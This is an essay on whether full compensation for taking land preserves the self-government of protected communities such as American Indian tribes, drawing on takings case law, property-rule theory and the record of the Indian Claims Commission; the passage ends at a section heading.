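# Whether Compensated Takings Preserve the Autonomy of a Protected Community

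## What a protected community holds, and the argument that payment is enough

A protected community is a group whose territory is guaranteed by a stronger power through a treaty, a statute or a clause of a constitution. American Indian reservations are the most familiar example. The stronger power usually keeps the right to take the land if it pays. Whether a community that is paid in full remains as able to govern itself as it was before is a question for both law and political philosophy, and American courts have dealt with it indirectly for two centuries. The same question would arise for a territory reserved for people to govern themselves within an economy run mostly by AI systems.

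In a treaty of March 1865 the United States agreed to set apart land on the Missouri River "for the occupation and future home of the Winnebago Indians, forever". A century later the Army Corps of Engineers wanted some of that land for a group of recreation lakes. On 24 March 1970 the government filed a declaration of taking in federal court and deposited its own estimate of the price, and title passed at once. The Winnebago Tribe objected that only Congress could set the treaty aside, and that Congress had not done so. In *United States v. 687.30 Acres of Land*, the trial judge, Robinson (1970), sided with the Army. He reasoned that it was enough for Congress to have approved the river works in general terms and left the choice of land to the Secretary of the Army. The only matter he left open for the tribe was the amount of compensation.

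A commission then heard evidence on price. On appeal, however, the Eighth Circuit's *U.S. v. Winnebago Tribe of Nebraska* (1976) let the tribe keep its Nebraska land because the government had not clearly shown that Congress meant to break the treaty. The government's only evidence was a general's letter from 1943 and some budget hearings at which nobody had mentioned the treaty. The size of the payment played no part in the result. Both sides accepted that Congress could have broken the treaty if it chose.

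In the 1950s, Congress chose to fund a reservoir on the Allegheny River that would flood Seneca land. The Seneca sued and lost. According to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Seneca Nation of Indians v. Brucker* (1958), Congress knew that the land would be flooded, that the Seneca were unwilling, and that the government could use eminent domain, the power to take property without the owner's consent.

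### The four parts of autonomy

A community's autonomy is its power to decide its own affairs. It has four parts: a veto over losing its land, rule over a territory, the means to live by its own choices, and continuity as a group.

The veto is the power to refuse, whatever the offer. Territorial rule is wider because it includes making laws. A tribe can decide who enters its reservation, on what terms, and how people behave once inside, whereas a private owner can refuse to sell a field but cannot make laws for it. In *Bad River Band v. Enbridge Energy Company* (2026), a case about an oil pipeline in Wisconsin, Judge Scudder repeated the old formula that a tribe has "dominion as well as sovereignty" over its land. The means are what the territory yields, such as fish, timber, pasture or rent. Continuity is survival as a group, with members, institutions and a way of passing both on.

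A community can lose one of these and keep all or most of the rest. The Missouri had shifted west and left part of the Winnebago treaty land in Iowa, where the Army brought a separate suit. The tribe's lawyer in that suit, whom the Bureau of Indian Affairs had hired, signed the land away in 1973, and the tribe did not appeal the final judgment. Judge Beam (1985), in *Bear v. United States*, found that the lawyer's signature was void and that the Army had no authority to take the land. The tribe still lost because a final judgment binds the parties even when it is wrong.

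The tribe's veto failed to protect some 1,600 acres of woodland and marsh, and for half a century it had no say over them. But it still had a government, a reservation of 117,000 acres, according to the Congressional Record's *Winnebago Land Transfer Act of 2023* (2024), and a wildlife and parks department ready to manage the lost land. The U.S. Congress' *Winnebago Land Transfer Act of 2023* (2024), which became law in July 2024, returned the land to trust for the tribe. The Army never built the project for which it had taken the land, according to ABC News' *US government must return land it took and never developed*.

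The Winnebago veto was also partial from the start, because it bound the Army but would not have bound Congress. A claim that a community has a veto is more useful if it specifies whom the veto binds.

### Sale, buyout, taking, award

People use the word "compensation" for quite different kinds of payment. In a purchase, the community itself agrees to a price and is free to refuse. The council of the Bad River Band of Lake Superior Chippewa had that choice in 1992, when it accepted $800,000 from the pipeline company Enbridge for a 50-year right of way across 13 parcels.

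In a buyout, the buyer makes an offer for all or most of a community's holdings, and each owner or member accepts or refuses alone. Piecemeal sales became possible on many reservations after Congress divided them into allotments, parcels assigned to individual members, in the late nineteenth century. In Thurston County, Nebraska, home of the Winnebago, the heirs of three allottees sold their parcels to one man, Thomas Ashford, between 1927 and 1929. Three sales are too few to count as a buyout, but the heirs made the decision individually, as owners do in a buyout.

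A government can take property without anyone's consent. Every sovereign state has this power without a constitutional grant, as the U.S. District Court for South Dakota explained in *United States v. 2,005.32 Acres of Land* (1958), and the Fifth Amendment limits its use by requiring just compensation. On this view, the government owes payment for using a power it already has.

A later award is different again, because the land was taken long before, perhaps generations earlier. The claimants receive money that settles the debt for the old loss, but they do not get the land back. In the Black Hills case of 1980, for example, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an award to the Sioux of $17.1 million plus interest from 1877.

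### Recognised and aboriginal title

The Constitution requires the United States to pay when it takes tribal land held under recognised title, which is title that Congress has confirmed by treaty or statute. It does not require payment for land held under aboriginal title, which rests on long occupation alone.

The leading case is *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955). The Tee-Hit-Ton, a Tlingit clan of about 65 members in Alaska, claimed more than 350,000 acres in and around the Tongass National Forest. In 1951 the Secretary of Agriculture sold a private company all the marketable timber in the area, and the clan sued for just compensation. It argued that its people had owned the land since time immemorial, and that in any case Congress had recognised their rights in statutes of 1884 and 1900, under which Indians in Alaska were not to be "disturbed in the possession" of land they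 used.

Justice Reed, for the majority, rejected both arguments. He read the statutes as keeping things as they were until Congress decided what to do. Without recognition, he wrote, occupancy "is not a property right", and the government may end it without paying. He had precedent going back to 1823. He was also mindful of the cost, as the government had warned in an earlier case that pending claims of this type, with interest, came to $9 billion. Reed concluded that payments for such land should remain a matter for Congress, given "the problem of the growth of the United States".

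Three justices dissented, but they did not challenge the general rule on unrecognised land. William Douglas argued that the 1884 statute had recognised long occupation, not that such occupation is property in itself. He quoted Benjamin Harrison, the senator in charge of the bill, who had told colleagues that his committee meant "absolutely to save the rights of all occupying Indians".

Reed also described the clan's claim as "more a claim of sovereignty than of ownership". Members used the land in common, with winter villages in sheltered spots and summer camps along the fishing streams. In 1955 this helped defeat their claim, because it did not look enough like property. In 2026, however, Scudder treated sovereignty as a reason to protect a tribe's land more firmly than an ordinary owner's. The Bad River Band had a treaty, unlike the Tee-Hit-Ton. A protected community has a guarantee by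 definition, so it is owed payment, but the stronger power decides which communities are owed it.

### Three rules on one reservation

The value of a guarantee depends on what an outsider must do to acquire the right it protects. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes three kinds of protection. Under a property rule, an outsider must buy the right from its holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, the outsider may take the right without consent by paying a price that an outside body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Under an inalienability rule, the holder may not transfer the right even to a willing buyer. The same house can be protected by all three, with a property rule applying when a neighbour wants to buy it, a liability rule when the government wants it for a public purpose, and an inalienability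 rule when the owner is drunk and therefore not allowed to sell it.

Their case for liability rules is mostly about the difficulty of bargaining. If a tract has 1,000 owners who each value their parcel at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to turn it into a park, the land is worth $8 million to the owners and $10 million to the town. A sale at a price between those figures could leave everyone better off. But any owner can hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, and if enough of them do, the total demand exceeds $10 million and the park isn't built. A liability rule avoids this problem by having an outside body set the price.

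Calabresi and Melamed concede that nobody can tell an owner who is holding out for a higher price from one who is attached to his land, and that eminent domain may "grossly undervalue" what the attached owner would really have sold for.

All three rules apply on the Bad River Reservation, about 125,000 acres beside Lake Superior that an 1854 treaty set apart for a group of Ojibwe, or Chippewa. Enbridge's Line 5 pipeline runs under 12 miles of it. The property rule is in section 324 of the federal code on Indian affairs, which forbids any right of way over tribal land without the consent of tribal officials. The company bought that consent for 13 parcels in 1992. On 12 other parcels, former allotments in which the Band had since acquired shares, the company's rights expired in June 2013. Mindful of a 2010 spill from another Enbridge pipeline, the Band asked for safety information. After years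 of talks, its council refused to renew the expired rights.

The inalienability rule is in section 177, which makes any sale of tribal land invalid without federal approval. The Band could not sell a parcel outright without that approval, even if every member wanted to. The Supreme Court once said the rule was meant to prevent "unfair, improvident or improper" sales, a purpose close to what Calabresi and Melamed call paternalism. Other judges have described the purpose more simply as keeping tribal land in tribal hands.

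The liability rule grew out of the lawsuit, without anyone enacting it, because Line 5 kept running. In 2023 the trial judge ordered Enbridge to pay $5,151,668 for its past trespass and a share of its profits from then on, and to leave the 12 parcels by June 2026. On 30 July 2026 the appeals court agreed that the company was trespassing and must leave. But it found the deadline too short, since a sudden closure could disrupt fuel supplies and put the United States in breach of a pipeline treaty with Canada. The company must have a reasonable chance to finish a new route around the reservation. Until it does, it stays without consent and pays an amount set by a court.

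The Band had objected that the delay amounted to an easement imposed by judges. Scudder answered that a delay in enforcing an order transfers no title, which is true, though the practical difference is hard to see while the delay lasts. Enbridge had sought an arrangement that would have made the liability rule permanent. According to the Bad River Band's *Enbridge Exploits U.S. Regulatory Gaps to Occupy Tribal Land* (2026), it asked the trial court that February for permission to stay indefinitely in return for rent.

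The price is still unsettled. An expert for the Band put Enbridge's gain from postponing the new route at about $296 million. The trial judge multiplied this by the Band's ownership share and by 0.36%, the fraction of the pipeline's length that lies on the 12 parcels, and arrived at $740,699. The appeals court saw no logic in multiplying by the fraction of the length. Without that step, the calculation gives roughly $206 million. The trial judge may still use profits instead, which would give a far smaller sum.

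A guarantee of compensation can supplement a veto by providing a remedy when someone ignores it. But suppose the Band's only right were to full payment from anyone who ran a pipeline across the reservation. Enbridge would have had no reason to negotiate. It could have built the pipeline, paid, and let a court settle any dispute over the amount, and the council's refusal would have had no legal effect. The Army proceeded this way in 1970, making its deposit and its declaration on the same day. When compensation is the only protection, a property rule becomes a liability rule, even though the written promise of a permanent home remains.

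The same change can come about through the law of remedies. To win an injunction ordering someone to stop, a claimant in federal court must show, among other things, that money would be an inadequate remedy. Scudder spent little time on this because courts treat land as unique, and the Band's sovereign power made the point stronger. A judge who believed that money could make the Band whole would have had a reason to refuse the injunction and award damages instead, so the belief that full payment is enough can determine whether the taker may stay.

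### The compensation argument

According to the compensation argument, full payment leaves a community as autonomous as it was before the taking. The argument depends on all five of its premises. If any one fails, a taking may still be lawful and fairly priced, but it does not preserve the community's autonomy.

1. Consent: a fully paid community is not wronged by losing its veto. The idea is that a veto matters as protection against a bad price, so that once the price is right there is nothing left to protect. Robinson relied in 1970 on a legal version of this, a Supreme Court decision of 1890 that Cherokee land, "like the lands held by private owners everywhere", was open to taking for public purposes if the government paid. The park with its thousand owners is the economic version.

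2. Measure: the payment covers the whole loss. An owner who values a parcel at $8,000 has to receive at least $8,000. The usual yardstick is fair market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. For a community the loss includes whatever its veto, its territorial rule and its continuity were worth to it, along with the acreage, so the premise requires that the sum reflect those as well.

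3. Replacement: money can buy what the land provided. A community might buy other land with its payment, or pay for food, housing and schooling that the old land used to support. Bad River offers a small example in its favour. Between 1993 and 2013 the Band acquired interests in 11 of the 15 allotted parcels on the pipeline's route, through a federal programme that helps tribes buy back lost land, and with those interests came the power to turn Enbridge down. The premise requires that suitable land, or some equivalent, be for sale, and that the power to govern come with it.

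4. Recipient: the community survives as owner of the money. Somebody has to receive the payment, and it may be the tribe as a body, its members in equal shares, or a single landowner. When a taker condemns an allotted parcel under section 357 of the same federal code, for instance, the money goes to the allottee. The premise is that after the payment there is still a group able to hold the money and decide together how to spend it.

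5. Enforcement: the payer will pay, and the community can hold it to that. This takes a lawyer, a court and a debtor who cannot cancel the debt. In 1970 the official whom Congress had charged with representing the Winnebago, the United States Attorney, declined to help them because he was already acting for the Army, and the court had to give the tribe extra time to find someone else. In the Tee-Hit-Ton case, the prospect of owing full value with interest was among the reasons Reed gave for leaving payment to the discretion of Congress, which would have been the one to pay.

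## What just compensation measures and what it leaves out

The premise of measure is that the payment covers the whole loss. The US Supreme Court took much the same view in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893), when it read the Fifth Amendment as entitling the owner to "a full and exact equivalent" for what the government takes. But the Court added in the same opinion that the compensation "is for the property, and not to the owner". The government therefore owes the owner of a farm what the farm is worth, regardless of who she is or how long her family has worked it.

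### How courts arrive at a price

*Just Undercompensation* (Lee, 2013) recounts how later decisions turned the equivalent into a sum that a court could calculate. In 1934 the Court capped just compensation at "market value fairly determined", and in 1943 it adopted the test of what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. A taking has no willing seller, so someone has to estimate the price. Courts prefer to use recent sales of the same property or similar ones. If there are too few, they may estimate the rent the property could earn and convert it into a present sum. As a last resort, they calculate the cost of rebuilding any structures on the land and subtract an amount for wear.

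Comparing sales works best where people often buy and sell similar property. Lee concedes that most land markets are thinner than that, and a reservation is an extreme case. The federal statute that voids sales of tribal land without government approval leaves appraisers with few sales to compare, so they have to use prices from land elsewhere that is not governed by a tribal council or covered by a treaty.

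The Court has given different reasons for leaving personal value out of just compensation. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), it accepted that an owner may have a unique need for a property or an unusual attachment to it, but called the loss of that value "part of the burden of common citizenship". In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), it pointed to "serious practical difficulties" in finding out what a property is worth to one person. Bell and Parchomovsky (2007), in *Taking Compensation Private*, explain that only the owner knows this figure, and she has reason to exaggerate it if she will be paid whatever she names.

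Anyone who gives the practical reason accepts that the owner has a real loss, which goes unpaid because there is no way to measure it. The reason from 1949 is a stronger claim, that the owner ought to bear the unpaid loss. That claim fits a protected community poorly. Fellow citizens share in the roads and reservoirs that takings make possible, and each runs some risk of losing land to them. A tribe with a treaty, however, holds its land under an agreement with the taker, and it can reply that the agreement already settled which burdens it would bear.

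### Kelo and the limit of public use

The amount of compensation matters more because the Fifth Amendment's other limit on takings, that they be for "public use", has become very weak. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the Supreme Court let the District of Columbia clear a large part of its southwest, including a shop in good condition, and transfer the land to a private developer. Thirty years later, the Court let Hawaii transfer land from landlords to their tenants, and held that a legislature needs only a legitimate purpose and a means that is not irrational.

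*Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) applied this lenient approach to family homes. As Nadler and Diamond (2008) recount in *Eminent Domain and the Psychology of Property Rights*, the drug company Pfizer had agreed to put its research headquarters in a declining waterfront district of New London, Connecticut, and the city's development agency planned offices, shops, a marina and high-end housing there. The city expected more than 1,000 jobs and higher tax revenue. The agency bought most of the 115 parcels it needed from willing sellers, but the owners of 15 refused to sell. One of them, Wilhelmina Dery, was born in her house in 1918 and had lived there ever since. The Court held, five to four, that economic development was a public use. The land where the houses had stood was still vacant in 2008.

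States may set a stricter rule, and Michigan's highest court did so in 2004. Such rules do not bind the federal government, which sought the land in the Winnebago and Seneca cases. Bell and Parchomovsky conclude that just compensation is now "the only meaningful safeguard" of private property against eminent domain. An owner with little hope of contesting the purpose can still argue over the amount. Judge Robinson left the Winnebago in that position in 1970.

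### What market value leaves out

In *Just Enough* (2013), Fennell counts three things that an owner loses in a taking and that market value does not cover.

Just compensation leaves out, among other things, the value owners place on their property above its market price. Most owners have not put their homes up for sale, which suggests that they would want more than that price. The extra value may come from memories and friendships, or from practical matters such as the cost of moving and the trouble of learning one's way around a new town.

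Just compensation also leaves out the share of a project's profit that an owner can normally bargain for when the project needs that particular parcel. Because the Bad River Band was free to refuse, it could bargain over what Enbridge stood to gain by postponing its new route. An appraiser who priced the 12 parcels by comparable sales would not count that gain.

The last thing just compensation leaves out is the owner's autonomy to choose when to sell. An owner who can stay as long as she likes may wait until her children have left or a job has come up elsewhere, and sell when the house no longer means much to her. In a taking, the government chooses the time, which may be when the house means most to her. An owner who can refuse to sell can also keep the property as an investment and pursue plans for it that nobody else believes in. Fennell calls this "the freedom to fail as well as to succeed".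 A protected community's veto is this choice of whether and when to sell.

Bell and Parchomovsky add a loss that arises only when a taker wants a whole neighbourhood, which they call the community premium. In 1981 Michigan's highest court allowed Detroit to clear the district of Poletown for a General Motors factory. The city took more than 1,000 homes, over 100 businesses, several churches and a hospital. Residents lost their separate properties and also the value of living in that neighbourhood, and American takings law pays nothing for the second loss. (Australian native title law, by contrast, now compensates a people's cultural loss separately.)

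Lee observes that if the destruction of a community is a loss to society as a whole, nobody can compensate for it, because society is the taker and cannot pay itself. That reasoning does not apply to a protected community, because the tribe that loses and the nation that takes are separate bodies. The nation could pay the tribe, but it is difficult to decide how much.

### A neighbourhood of 100 homes

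Suppose a taker wants a neighbourhood of 100 homes. Each has a market value of $200,000, but its owner would accept no less than $300,000, even if the rest of the neighbourhood stayed intact. Just compensation is the market value, so each owner receives $100,000 less than her minimum price. The taker pays $20 million in total, which is $10 million less than the sum of the owners' minimum prices.

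The $300,000 figure assumes that an owner leaves while her neighbours stay. She can still come back for church on Sunday, and her neighbours still have one another. If everyone has to leave at once, the residents lose these ties too. A buyer would not have paid her for her friendships, because they do not come with the house and they depend on other people staying. If this loss is $30,000 a household, a figure chosen only for illustration, it adds $3 million to the total loss, and the payment then covers about 61% of what the residents have lost.

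| | Per home | 100 homes |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, which the taker pays | $200,000 | $20 million |
| Owner's lowest price if the neighbourhood stayed whole | $300,000 | $30 million |
| Shortfall before counting neighbours | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Value of neighbours, lost when everyone leaves | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Full shortfall | $130,000 | $13 million |

Some states require payment above market value. Michigan's constitution sets the minimum for a main residence at 125% of market value, which would give each owner $250,000. Missouri requires 150% for property that one family has owned for 50 years or more. That would raise the payment to $300,000 and close the gap for individual owners, but it still wouldn't compensate them for losing their neighbours. It closes the gap only because of the numbers in this example, since a fixed percentage isn't based on what a given owner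 would accept.

Bell and Parchomovsky propose that owners set the price themselves. The government announces which properties it wants, every owner names a figure, and the government either pays or drops the plan. If it drops the plan, an owner who ever sells for less than her figure must pay the government the difference. She also pays property tax on the higher value. The extra tax goes to a charity of her choice, so that the government cannot raise revenue by announcing sham projects.

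With a 1% tax on full market value, an owner in the example normally pays $2,000 a year. If she truthfully declares $300,000 and the government drops the project, she pays $3,000. If she declares $500,000, she pays $5,000, and if she later sells for $300,000, she owes the government another $200,000. Because owners name their figures after learning that the whole neighbourhood is at stake, each could also include the $30,000 for her neighbours. The total could then approach $33 million, and the government would go ahead only if the project were worth that much to it.

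Bell and Parchomovsky's scheme might measure personal value tolerably well in a suburb, but it would not do so on a reservation. They admit that the penalties are imperfect, since an elderly owner who never means to sell has little to fear from a ban on selling cheaply. A tribe is permanently in that position, because it cannot sell its land without federal approval and may never want to. It also generally pays no local property tax on land that the United States holds in trust for it. Neither penalty would affect it, so it could veto a taking by naming a high enough figure. Bell and Parchomovsky say that their scheme cannot extend to land owned by tax-exempt organisations unless the land is subject to regular taxes.

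### The case for paying market value and no more

Lee doubts that just compensation leaves much out. A homeowner sells voluntarily only if the price covers everything the house means to her, including her memories, and the cost of moving. Market prices come from many such sales, so he thinks they already include a typical amount of attachment. Apart from the loss of autonomy, the owner goes uncompensated only for any attachment beyond that amount.

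Fennell replies that people who sell their homes are not typical owners. Many have just changed jobs or moved in with a partner, and some never cared much for the house. Suppose two owners value identical houses at $200,000 and $300,000, and two buyers would each pay up to $250,000. The buyers bid the first house up to just under $250,000. That price would be the same even if the second owner were so attached to the other house that they valued it at $3 million. Fennell compares this to the market for second-hand wedding rings, where nobody would expect prices to reflect what a typical spouse feels about the ring.

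Lee's answer, which works for ordinary suburbs, is that many people who have not sold do not know what their house would fetch. In a 2011 survey by the mortgage company Fannie Mae, 38% of homeowners said they never or almost never checked their home's value. But a community that has turned down an actual offer, as the Bad River council did, knows what it could get for the land and still wants to keep it.

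Lee's argument about fairness is stronger. It starts from the holdout problem, as in Calabresi and Melamed's park example. In Lee's version, a public project needs four adjoining parcels, three owners agree to sell, and the fourth, Ann, demands a huge sum. Lee compares her to a neighbour who creates a nuisance, since her demand interferes with the use of the other three parcels. He adds that nuisance law gives no remedy to a person whose sensitivity is far greater than normal. He thinks a similar social duty applies to an owner whose attachment to her land is far greater than normal, so even if she is sincere, she should not expect the public to pay for all of that attachment.

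Some owners would refuse any sum. If fairness required the government to meet their price, it could never take their land, and eminent domain would end. Other owners have a price so high that paying it would use up most of a project's benefits or stop the project. Lee argues that a society may reasonably go ahead even when one owner loses more than everyone else gains, if the gains go to many people who need them. He is less sure about sentimental value, but a childhood home seems to him to deserve more than an elaborate weathervane.

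Holdouts may be less of a threat than this suggests. The economist Gary Becker, whom Bell and Parchomovsky quote, pointed out that a road can usually take another path and a power plant can go on another site, so a buyer can make owners compete. Enbridge's new route around the Bad River Reservation is a good example.

Lee's fairness argument also depends on whom the owner is compared with, and he uses other owners of similar property in the same locality. In the example of the 100 homes, every owner wants $300,000, which is normal among the neighbours but unusual compared with people elsewhere who sell for $200,000. Similarly, a tribe's wish to stay on its reservation is normal among its members but looks eccentric compared with what people in the surrounding county want. Lee was writing about individual homeowners and did not have to choose between these comparisons. For a protected community,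 how much of the loss the taker may fairly leave unpaid depends on which comparison is used.

Fennell agrees more with Lee's conclusion than with his economic reasoning. She thinks market value may be "just enough" because owners also receive the public goods that takings make possible. But this bargain must be reciprocal, and she notes that it fails if governments regularly use eminent domain on behalf of powerful private parties against weaker people.

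### What takers pay in practice

The gap would matter less if takers usually paid above market value, and there is evidence that many do. Fennell cites law professor Nicole Garnett, who found that federal and state relocation laws entitle displaced owners to significantly more than market value, and that officials often negotiate higher payments before going to court. Fennell also cites Yun-chien Chang's study of New York City court cases from 1990 to 2003, which found that claims, offers and awards all tended to exceed statistical estimates of market value. Private buyers may also pay a premium, as a power company did when it bought out the village of Cheshire, Ohio.

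Older studies that Bell and Parchomovsky report are less encouraging. One covered 2,409 parcels in Nassau County, New York, between 1960 and 1964. Most owners settled, and in 88.3% of the settlements they received less than the average of the county's own appraisals. Patricia Danzon, who studied Chicago in the 1960s, found that the owner of a parcel worth $7,000 received about $5,000, while the owner of one worth $40,000 might receive two or three times its value. She attributed the difference to lawyers' fees. The city used the same salaried lawyers for every case, but only the owners of valuable parcels had enough at stake to hire better ones.

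These findings are compatible because the studies cover different places, periods and procedures. The Chicago pattern suggests that a poor community on cheap land could fare badly. However, all the studies compare payments with market value, not with what the owners would have accepted. In the example, a taker could pay 20% above market value and still leave every owner $60,000 short of that amount, before counting the neighbours' losses.

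### What people object to in a forced sale

Nadler and Diamond ran two experiments on how people react to losing a home to eminent domain. In the first, 568 volunteers, recruited by email and mostly homeowners, imagined owning a house worth $200,000 that had been in the family for either 2 years or 100. The county wanted the land for a children's hospital, for a shopping mall, or for a purpose it did not state. It offered a very similar property nearby, also worth $200,000, and all moving expenses. If the owner and the county could not agree, the county could go to court and take the house for $200,000 in cash. The volunteers said how much more they would need in order to accept the offer.

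Only 19.3% accepted the swap as it stood. About 36% wanted at least another $100,000, and a further 9.4% said no sum would be enough. Length of ownership made the clearest difference. People whose families had owned the house for 2 years asked for an average of $27,200 extra, while those whose families had owned it for a century asked for $75,500. The share who refused any sum rose from 5.2% to 13.7%. People thought better of the county's motives when the land was for a hospital, but they asked for only slightly less, an average of $43,600 compared with $50,500 otherwise, and that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

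In the second experiment, a private developer proposed the same kind of swap to 313 people, with no mention of eminent domain. Fifteen percent refused at any price (7% of short-term owners and 23% of long-term owners). Participants then learned that the deal had fallen through and that the county would take the property for $200,000. On nine-point scales, their average rating of how they felt about moving fell from 3.81 to 2.12, and their average rating of its fairness fell from 4.47 to 2.60. Even people who had owned the land for 2 years and were making way for a children's hospital rated the taking 5.8 on average, where 9 meant very wrong.

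The experiment cannot show how much of the drop was due to coercion, because the forced sale differed in other ways too. It was a worse deal, without the replacement property and moving expenses, and the government had replaced the developer.

The refusals are a better test of the premise because they came from people who were offered an equivalent property. Nadler and Diamond borrow the word "holdins" for owners who refuse out of attachment rather than to get more money. Refusing on a questionnaire has no consequences, and some of these people might change their minds if offered real money. Still, at the rate in the first experiment, about nine of the 100 owners in the neighbourhood would refuse to sell at any price, so no bonus could fully compensate them.

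### Whether a larger payment could cover the power to refuse

Lee and Fennell agree that market value includes nothing for an owner's lost autonomy, but they disagree about whether money could make up for that loss. Lee thinks it can, at least in part. Money gives a person more options, much as damages do for someone whose options were reduced by an injury. Paying can also express respect, because the taker accepts a limit on its own freedom after limiting the owner's. Lee remarks that burning the money would express the same respect, though giving it to the owner does more good.

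One proposal would pay the same fixed sum to everyone who loses a home. A 5% bonus gives $50,000 to the owner of a $1 million property and $5,000 to the owner of a $100,000 one, although their autonomy is worth the same. A flat sum would help a community on cheap land much more than a percentage would. But the payments would go to individual members, even though the veto belonged to the tribe as a whole.

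Lee also says that the payment must be large enough to matter to the payer. The $13 million missing from the example might matter a great deal to a small city, but a national government would hardly notice it. To keep expressing respect, the payment would have to grow with the taker's wealth.

In Fennell's view, money cannot compensate for lost autonomy at all. For a protected community, one reason to agree with her has little to do with feelings. If the taker pays the full $33 million and the 100 households buy a new site and settle there together, the taker can condemn that site the following year on the same terms, even if it could really replace the old one. A higher price gives the community real protection by making this less likely, since the taker may decide that the land is not worth it, but the decision still belongs to the taker. No amount of compensation restores the community's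 power to refuse unless the taker also agrees to give up its power to condemn the new site.

Fennell has suggested a way for owners to use their autonomy without anyone having to price it. The government would need the owner's advance consent for a taking that would benefit a private party and whose public use is doubtful. A community could similarly list in its treaty the kinds of taking it will accept and the payment for each, while keeping its veto over everything else.

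## The Indian Claims Commission: a tribunal that could award only money

American tribes had lost most of their land long before anyone offered to compensate them for being underpaid. From 1946 to 1978 a federal tribunal, the Indian Claims Commission, heard their claims for those losses. It could award only money, so it never returned any land. Taos Pueblo in New Mexico had to go to Congress to recover its sacred Blue Lake, which it did in 1970.

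### Why Congress created the Commission

In 1863 Congress barred tribes from bringing treaty claims in the Court of Claims, the court that heard suits for money against the United States. From 1881 a tribe could sue there if Congress passed a special act allowing its case. According to the Indian Claims Commission's *Final Report*, tribes had filed almost 200 claims by 1946 and won awards on only 29. The court dismissed most of the others on technicalities.

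Members of Congress were tired of the system too. Henry Jackson, who chaired the House Committee on Indian Affairs, complained in 1945 of "being harassed constantly" by separate bills, and wanted a commission that would dispose of the claims for good. Others supported him for different reasons. *Claims Arising* (Tiro, 2008) explains that officials from the Roosevelt years wanted to make up for past wrongs, while a growing group in Congress wanted to settle the government's debts so that it could end its relations with tribes, a policy known as termination. *Manifesting a Better Destiny* (Derocher, 2022) adds that many Native Americans had just served in the Second World War, and that the United States wanted to look better to countries emerging from colonial rule.

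These groups could agree on a final settlement because they meant different things by it. To the reformers it meant that tribes would at last get a hearing, while to the supporters of termination it meant giving the Indian "his walking papers", as the Commission's historian put it.

### What the Commission could hear

Any tribe, band or other "identifiable group" of American Indians could bring a claim, but an individual could not. The wrong had to have occurred before 13 August 1946, and claimants had five years to file. In return, the government gave up the defence that a claim was too old. By the deadline, 176 tribes and bands had filed 370 petitions, which the Commission divided into 617 numbered cases, or dockets.

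The 1946 Act covered ordinary legal claims, including claims under treaties, and claims for land that the government took without paying the agreed price. It also let the Commission treat a treaty as if it had been revised because of fraud, duress or "unconscionable consideration", meaning a price low enough to shock the conscience. The Act even allowed claims that no existing rule of law recognised, if they were based on "fair and honorable dealings".

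The Act required payment for land held under aboriginal title, though the Constitution did not. The Court of Claims interpreted the Act this way in 1955, the year of the Tee-Hit-Ton decision, in a case brought by the Otoe and Missouria. Most of the petitions depended on aboriginal title, so most would have failed without that ruling.

Few tribes used the clause on fair and honorable dealings. Wishart (2001), in *Belated Justice?*, blames their lawyers, who had no precedents for moral claims and preferred to argue about the price of land. The Fort Sill Apache did make a broader claim, seeking compensation for the more than twenty years the Army held them as prisoners of war after Geronimo's uprising. The Commission dismissed it, reasoning that imprisonment injures individuals, who could not sue. The lawyers then argued that captivity had kept the tribe "from functioning as a tribe", which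 is close to a claim for loss of continuity. This version survived a motion to dismiss but, according to Derocher, seems to have lost in the end.

### How a land claim became a sum of money

A tribe first had to prove that it had owned the land, either by pointing to a treaty or statute that recognised its title or by showing that it alone had used and occupied a definable territory since time immemorial. Anthropologists and historians testified for both sides, with the tribe's experts arguing for the largest possible territory and the government's for the smallest. Many tribes had shared land, and when two had shared an area, usually neither could recover anything for it. Richard Yarborough, the commissioner who oversaw the official map of these territories, admitted that Indian title was "completely a creation of our legal system".

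The tribe then had to prove that the government was liable. Most tribes had given up land by treaty for some payment, so they had to show that the price was unconscionable. The Commission eventually applied that term to prices below half of the land's market value. Under that test, a tribe that had received 40% of the value could recover the other 60%, while a tribe that had received 60% could recover nothing. The Court of Claims, which heard appeals, often softened the rule by finding that the land was worth more than the Commission thought, or that the tribe had received less.

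The Commission then valued the land as of the date of the treaty or taking and ignored any later rise in value, even one caused by the discovery of oil. Where settlers had moved in gradually, there was no obvious date, so one had to be chosen.

Appraisers then estimated what an informed buyer, meaning a settler or investor, would have paid on that date. The Court of Claims said in 1955 that "berries and wild fruits" were no basis for valuing land. The Commission valued the plains that the Crow ceded in Wyoming and Montana in 1868 at 40 cents an acre. It valued land that the Turtle Mountain Chippewa ceded in North Dakota in 1892 at $6.50 an acre, because settlers had nearly reached it. A Crow chief had told a trapper in the 1830s that his people's country was in "exactly the right place", but the appraisers did not use that kind of evidence. They used the prices at which the government later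 sold land to settlers, which Wishart points out were below market value because the government was subsidising settlement. A taker that also sells the neighbouring land can therefore lower the price it has to pay.

The two sides' figures could be far apart. For land in Nebraska that the Pawnee ceded in 1857, the tribe's experts proposed $17.4 million and the government's proposed $2.4 million. The Commission settled on $4.9 million. The parties also disagreed about how much the United States had originally paid. The Pawnee put the payment at $840,450, while the government put it at over $4.6 million, nearly twice its own experts' valuation of the land. The Commission decided on $1.5 million.

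Wishart calculates that, across 149 of the Commission's dockets, the government had originally paid an average of 9.4 cents an acre for land that the Commission valued at $1.02.

The Commission next subtracted offsets, sums the government had spent for the tribe's benefit without any obligation to do so. The Act excluded spending on health, education and administration, among other things, but food, farm equipment and land could still count. One study of 186 dockets found that offsets reduced awards by only about 2% overall. But they slowed cases, because the government's lawyers asked for far more than they got. In one case the Commission decided in 1957, they asked for $2 million, won $400,000, and lost even that on a rehearing.

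Lawyers could take up to 10% of the award. Expert witnesses were a separate cost, and from 1963 a tribe without other funds could borrow from the government to pay them. After an award, Congress appropriated the money, and the Treasury held it in trust, with interest, until a distribution plan was approved. Most of the money went to tribal members in equal shares.

Each member's share of an award was often small. The Yankton Sioux won $1.25 million in 1969 for land covered by a treaty of 1825. Their expert witnesses cost $250,000 and their lawyers $40,000. The tribe kept a quarter of what was left, and each member received $249.

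### When the government owed interest

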